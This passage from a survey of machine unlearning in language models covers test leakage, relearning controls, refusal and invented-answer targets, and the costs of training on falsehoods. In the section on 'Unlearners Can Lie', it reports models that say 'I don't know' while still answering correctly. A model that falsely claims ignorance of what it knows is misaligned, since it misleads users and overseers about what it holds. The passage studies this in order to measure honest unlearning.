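Training a model on some facts can help it guess related ones, which raises its score on them even if it never knew any of these facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show this with TOFU in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each fictional author in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some of the questions. Its accuracy on the others rose significantly. The model could not have been recovering anything, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions or answers were written.

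They make a similar complaint about tests that automatically search for a string of text to put before each question. In one published test, the string had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold about 1,500 bits. Recording the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. The string itself could therefore have held the answers that seemed to come from the model.

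The string had room for the answers, but this doesn't show that it contained them, particularly as the search used fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues also searched for a string using a copy of a model that had trained on the test itself. That string raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a prompt can give a model outside help, though some of the gain may come from better test-taking rather than from facts. In a separate test on an unlearned model, a string produced 53.9% accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but only 26.3% when the model had to write its answer.

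Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will use the model. Evaluators would then state how much information their test can add, and report scores for several formats together. Feng and colleagues also recommend tests for memorized text as a demanding standard. A model fails if it still reproduces a removed passage from a much shorter prompt, but a model that passes may still know the facts.

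The criticism applies less to Deeb and Roger's birthday results than to their results on facts from pretraining. For the birthdays, they ran a control with a model that had never seen them, the kind of check that Feng and colleagues' Phi-1.5 experiment suggests is needed. No such model was available for the pretraining facts, so part of the 88% could come from learning how to take the test. That probably doesn't explain most of the 88%, because questions about one school subject should reveal little about another.

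The best control is to give the retrained model the same further training. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, do this for systems that store facts about people and things as a network of links. Their measure, leakage, subtracts the retrained model's improvement from the unlearned one's:

$$\text{leakage} = \big[s(u(\theta_U)) - s(\theta_U)\big] - \big[s(u(\theta_R)) - s(\theta_R)\big].$$

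The score $s$ measures how highly a model ranks the removed facts. $\theta_U$ and $\theta_R$ are the unlearned and retrained models, and $u$ is ordinary further training that contains none of those facts. Suppose $u$ raises the unlearned model's score from 5 to 25 and the retrained model's from 4 to 12. The leakage is 20 − 8 = 12 points. A model can gain the other 8 points without ever having seen the facts, because in such networks facts help predict one another.

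This control also works for Q2, where a split into independent facts is impossible. It also avoids the need to choose a fixed relearning limit, which matters because most of Yang and Yeung's retrained models failed the one they used. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison on TOFU and found that its own method resisted relearning better than the alternatives, but not as well as retraining did.

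### Hosted models and released weights

When a company keeps a model's weights private, users see only the model's answers. Answering every query as a model retrained without the data would is then enough by definition, however quickly the model could relearn the topic. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) goes further and argues that the retrained model is an unreliable standard, because what matters is whether outputs cause harm.

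The company can test only some of the queries users might send, so a relearning test provides useful indirect evidence. If independent facts return after a little training, the knowledge is still in the weights, and an unusual prompt might also elicit it. A company that lets customers fine-tune the model, or regularly updates it, also needs to know how the model behaves after further training.

Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can train them, so equal answers on the day of release give little assurance about how the model will answer later. Relearning equivalence is the appropriate standard, and a developer should report how much training the unlearned model needs to relearn the topic, alongside the same figure for a retrained model or a smaller stand-in. The comparison measures whether unlearning worked, but the retrained model's figure matters more for safety. If even that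 model could learn a hazardous topic with little training, perfect unlearning would not make the weights safe to release.

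## Choosing the output instead of predicting it

A developer could decide what the model should say about tarn blight instead of predicting what a model trained without the 1,000 documents would have said. If they want the model to answer Q1 with "I can't help with questions about tarn blight", they can train it to give that reply and check whether it does. This doesn't require retraining a model from scratch or choosing which random seed to use.

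### Deleting data and following a policy

Yoon and colleagues call the older goal dataset-defined deletion, because a list of training examples defines the task and the retrained model is the standard. In policy-defined control, somebody decides what the model may say. Yoon and colleagues accept that policy-defined control is often enough when a company only needs to control outputs. They object that researchers call both goals unlearning and then treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

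*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) states a policy goal precisely. For every query $x$ and every listed piece of knowledge $k$, the model must satisfy

$$\Pr[y \in \mathcal{Y}(k) \mid x] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the reply, $\mathcal{Y}(k)$ is the set of replies that reveal $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The model must also keep its other abilities. Neither the training data nor a retrained model appears in the condition. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. A retrained model that gives 31 °C in 20% of its replies to Q2 breaks the condition, although it is exactly what deletion produces. A model that always refuses Q2 meets the condition but doesn't match the retrained model.

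It can also be hard to decide which related facts a policy should cover. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A policy on tarn blight would have to specify whether the model may give the growth limits of the disease's relatives, since a user could estimate the answer to Q2 from them. That choice depends on what the developer wants to prevent, so it can't be determined from any amount of training data.

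A policy supplies a target answer, which many unlearning methods lack. Ordinary training shows a model the reply it should give, but gradient ascent shows it only a reply to avoid, so the model could instead name a relative of *Morvella pallida*, refuse, or repeat one word. Researchers have filled this gap with four kinds of target: a generic continuation, a refusal, an admission of ignorance and an invented answer.

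### A generic continuation

In an early method, Eldan and Russinovich (*Who's Harry Potter?*, 2023) tried to estimate what a model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books would have predicted at each token in them. They called this the generic prediction and estimated it in two ways.

One was to train the model further on the books and see which tokens became more likely. In the formula

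$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{base}}),$$

each $v$ lists a model's scores for the possible next tokens, "reinforced" marks the model with the extra training, and $\alpha$ is a positive number. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so only increases count. Suppose a text begins "The organism that causes tarn blight is". The original model gives "Morvella" a score of 8 and "a" a score of 6, while the reinforced model gives them 11 and 5. With $\alpha = 1$, "Morvella" drops to 8 − 3 = 5 and "a" stays at 6. The generic prediction is then "a", which might continue as "a fungus".

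The formula can go wrong when both models' top tokens come from the books. If the original model's top token is "Ron" and the reinforced model's is "Hermione", the formula penalizes only "Hermione" and makes "Ron" even more likely. Eldan and Russinovich therefore also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, with ordinary replacements such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They used the original model to predict each next token in passages with these replacements, then trained it to make the same predictions on the original passages.

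This took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 to pretrain the model, Llama 2 7B. After 120 training steps, the probability that "magic" follows "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to practically zero, and none of the model's scores on seven common benchmarks had dropped by more than 2.3 points. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described a British actor, writer and director.

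For Q1, the replacement technique would swap tarn blight for another disease and teach the model to name that disease's organism. For Q2, a closely related disease would give a temperature near 30 °C, as retraining probably would, but an unrelated one might give 15 °C. The estimate therefore depends on who picks the replacements and how. Eldan and Russinovich expected the method to be less suited to non-fiction and textbooks. That fits the MUSE results for news articles, where the model lost much of what it should have kept.

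Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, gave the name swap a causal interpretation. Their example is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. The facts about him, $E$, affect both the text that a model reads, $X$, and the word that comes next, $Y$. To remove their effect, the method averages over the facts that might have been true of him:

$$p(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e).$$

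Each $e$ is a set of facts borrowed from another real person. The method replaces the original name in the text with that person's name, tells the model to use information it learned in training about that person, and restores the original name in the prediction. Eldan and Russinovich's technique is the special case with a single replacement.

This formula also contains a "do", but it describes a different intervention from deleting documents. It keeps the model's input text fixed and hypothetically changes the facts about Wattenbach, whereas deletion changes the training data and leaves those facts the same. The two interventions can give different answers, and did in tests. On TOFU, using one replacement came closer to the retrained model than averaging over many. On questions about real people, more than 90% of the time, a model trained on the average of 20 replacements answered that the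 information was unavailable.

Averaging can produce this reply. Suppose we replace tarn blight with each of 20 diseases in turn, and each time the model gives a different organism a probability of 80% and "unknown" a probability of 5%. After averaging, each organism has 4% and "unknown" still has 5%, so "unknown" becomes the most likely answer. The admission of ignorance comes from the averaging, so it isn't evidence of what a retrained model would say. TOFU's retrained models, for example, guessed plausible professions instead of admitting ignorance. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of how many replacements to use as a trade-off between resembling the retrained model and making fewer things up.

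### Refusals and admissions of ignorance

"I can't discuss tarn blight" and "I don't know which organism causes tarn blight" would both withhold the organism's name from the user, but only the second is a claim about the model's knowledge.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, argue that successful unlearning should also produce an admission of ignorance. They reason that an unlearned model should treat a removed fact as the original model treats facts it never saw, and that developers usually train chat models to admit ignorance in such cases. The argument holds only if that training worked, and the published replies of Rathi and Radford's small chat models showed no sign of it. An admission of ignorance is a doubtful estimate of how a model would answer if the data had been removed, though a developer may still have good reasons to choose it as the target.

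Li and colleagues used knowledge editing, a family of techniques for changing particular facts in a model, to replace each answer with a statement of ignorance or a refusal. Before the edits, Llama 2 7B scored 0.82 for word overlap with the right answers. AlphaEdit, one of the techniques, reduced this to 0.08 on 40 facts to forget while keeping 0.69 on other facts. WISE, another technique, scored 0.28 on the facts to forget and 0.76 on the others. When the researchers rephrased the questions about the 40 facts, the scores rose to 0.14 for AlphaEdit and 0.46 for WISE, so some of the suppression depended on the wording.

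The models did not always refuse sensibly. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago." Li and colleagues then had the original model write a separate refusal for each question and used these refusals as the targets. Twenty people rated the resulting replies as fitting the questions better.

A model can also say "I don't know" when it does know. *Unlearners Can Lie* counts unlearning as honest only if the model loses the knowledge, admits that it doesn't know, and keeps to that answer under mild follow-up questions. In its tests, a method that trained models to say "I don't know" produced many refusals, but the models still picked the right answer to many of WMDP's biology questions.

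The paper also measures how often a model that refuses a question refuses again when asked a second time. If a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and refuses 60 of those again, its refusals are 75% stable and its refusal rate after two rounds is 60%. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Some models that had unlearned by gradient ascent chose it often, but the rate fell towards chance when the researchers shuffled the options, because those models had been choosing an option by its position.

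None of the nine existing methods tested met all the conditions. The paper's own method, ReVa, takes a model that has already unlearned through RMU and trains it to admit ignorance. After two rounds of questions, its refusal rate was nearly twice that of the next best method. This order makes sense because "I don't know" is only true once the knowledge is gone.

### An invented answer

*CiPO* is a method for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that has learned to end with "I don't know" may still mention the removed fact in those steps, so *CiPO* replaces the steps as well as the answer. After the original model makes up a false name for Q1, it also writes reasoning that leads to that name. In each round of training, the developer collects the current model's reply to Q1 and trains the model to prefer the invented reasoning and name over that reply.

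In practice, *CiPO* replaces the removal counterfactual with a reply the developer chooses, though the paper presents these replies as estimates of that counterfactual. Its causal diagram shows the forget set affecting both the reasoning and the answer, and it describes unlearning as cutting both links. But the original model writes each invented answer by changing the true one, so the answer still depends on the forget set. A retrained model would sometimes guess Q2 correctly, but the invented answers are always wrong because they have to differ from the true one.

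One test used 260 questions about public figures, half of them to forget, and a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training target | Right answers, facts to forget | Leakage in the reasoning (0 to 1) | Right answers, facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.0% | 0.79 | 79.1% |
| "I don't know" as the answer only | 5.4% | 0.64 | 10.4% |
| Reasoning that ends in "I don't know" | 55.0% | 0.53 | 49.6% |
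| Invented reasoning and answer (*CiPO*) | 31.8% | 0.44 | 81.5% |

The models trained to say "I don't know" also refused many questions they should have answered. *CiPO* avoided this, but its model still correctly answered nearly a third of the questions it was supposed to forget, which seems inconsistent with the paper's description of the removal as complete.

### What invented answers cost

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared several targets on facts about 200 public figures. They divided the accuracy a model lost on facts to keep by the accuracy it lost on facts to forget, so losses of 20 and 40 points would give a ratio of 0.5. They also measured how often the models avoided making things up on HaluEval, a general test of fabrication.

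| Method | Cost, Llama 3 8B | No fabrication, Llama 3 8B | Cost, Mistral 7B | No fabrication, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 70.8% | – | 81.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 65.7% | 0.45 | 77.2% |
| Training on refusals | 0.44 | 85.1% | 0.50 | 76.4% |
| Preferring refusals to true answers | 0.54 | 91.8% | 0.58 | 71.5% |
| Training on invented passages | 1.30 | 38.2% | 1.60 | 70.6% |
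| Preferring invented answers (DPO) | 0.92 | 44.9% | 0.91 | 33.5% |
| Preferring invented answers (AltPO) | 0.61 | 45.4% | 0.71 | 56.6% |

All three methods with invented answers made both models fabricate more on unrelated subjects, by 11 to 48 points. Training on refusals seems to help Llama, but Ye and colleagues suspect that the test rewards a model for refusing too much. On Mistral, training the model to prefer refusals did almost as much harm as training it on invented passages, so invented answers are not the only possible cause, though they are the most consistent one in these results.

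Part of the damage to other knowledge may come from targets that contradict one another. If a developer invents each passage separately, Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one and in Tokyo in another. Some conflicts are harder to spot, as when separate changes to his father and grandfather produce an impossible family. With tarn blight, the developer might name a bacterium as the cause in one document but still recommend a fungicide in another. Ye and colleagues compared how the two passages in a pair would each change the model's weights. The changes conflicted in nearly half the pairs of invented passages, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones.

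They then wrote one consistent false profile for each person, generated 500 passages from it and replaced any that departed from it, which almost eliminated the conflicts. Accuracy on the facts to forget fell from 48.8% with the original invented passages to 37.6% with the consistent ones. A mixture with 90% consistent passages brought no such gain in forgetting. Accuracy on the facts to keep stayed near 57%, so consistency did not repair the damage to other knowledge. It also required a lot of extra writing and checking.

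It also means the model still trains on falsehoods, which Ye and colleagues blame for the spread of fabrication. A retrained model may make up a name for Q1 because it lacks the right one, but that gap should not make it invent more facts about railways. If an unlearned model does so, it has diverged from the retrained model, even when their answers to Q1 are similar.

### Three ways of not knowing

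A model may reply "I don't know" to Q1 because it never saw the documents or has forgotten them exactly, because unlearning removed most of what it learned from them, or because someone trained it to withhold what it learned. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) distinguish these three conditions and argue that people who want something removed may be entitled to more than the last and weakest.

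A model can retain information without outputting it. When users found that GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, could reproduce public code almost word for word, the company added a filter that blocks exact matches, but the model kept what it had learned from the code. Forgetting can also be imperfect. In a hypothetical case, a model links the unusual name of a man called Dorian to false accusations of fraud. An approximate unlearning method might weaken the link, but traces could remain, and Dorian would have no reliable way to check.

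Aslam and colleagues' example of never knowing shows that retraining is sometimes a matter of choice. Before releasing version 2.0 of its image generator Stable Diffusion, Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data and trained again from scratch. It did not remove the work of artists who had objected to the model copying their styles. Aslam and colleagues reason that nobody can demand the impossible of a developer, but that a company which has retrained for one purpose can't claim that retraining for another is impossible.

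Aslam and colleagues also argue that a perfect filter might not satisfy someone with a claim to the data. If a state records its citizens' movements and promises never to use the records, the citizens can still object that it has them. This argument is convincing for personal data but matters less for tarn blight, where the people who wrote the documents may have no complaint and the developer mainly wants to keep the answer from users. Even there, a model that knows but doesn't act is only as safe as its refusals are reliable. They want developers to state which of the three conditions they are aiming for and to justify any choice weaker than never knowing.

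### When a stated target is enough

For a hazardous topic, a stated target has a clear advantage over the retrained model. A model retrained without the 1,000 documents could still make a good guess at Q2, while a policy can require the model to refuse the question. The developer can also test directly whether the model follows the policy. If a model revealed the temperature in 1% of its replies, a test of 300 independent replies would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one disclosure.

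Such a test covers only the kinds of question it includes. In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), researchers made language models unlearn a single example and then asked them 50 similar questions. The unlearning often had little effect on the answers, and in other cases the model lost its basic ability to answer the questions. A chosen reply to Q1 also doesn't settle what the model should do if a user asks for a story in which a botanist names the organism. The developer can extend the policy to stories, but each extension is a new decision. A retrained model would already have some reply to every query, including those nobody thought to test.

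*CiPO* warns that consistent refusals may also show an attacker which data a developer removed. If a model names the organisms behind 99 leaf diseases and refuses only for tarn blight, users learn that someone treats tarn blight differently. That may do little harm when the danger is already public. It is worse for someone who asked a company to remove a private record, because the refusal suggests that the record existed. An invented answer hides the removal better, but it may spread a new falsehood about that person.

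Some people object to using the retrained model as a standard because it tends to make things up. Yoon and colleagues reply that deletion is meant only to remove the data's influence, not to guarantee true answers. A developer who also wants the model to admit ignorance should state that as an additional goal.

A policy on outputs doesn't justify a claim that the data are gone. In another of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a company trains a model without permission on mathematical solutions written by someone else's AI. It later trains the model to refuse the questions those solutions answer, but the model is still better at other problems because of what it learned from them. Refusing would be enough to pass a removal test that used only those questions, but the owner of the solutions could fairly say that the company was still using them.
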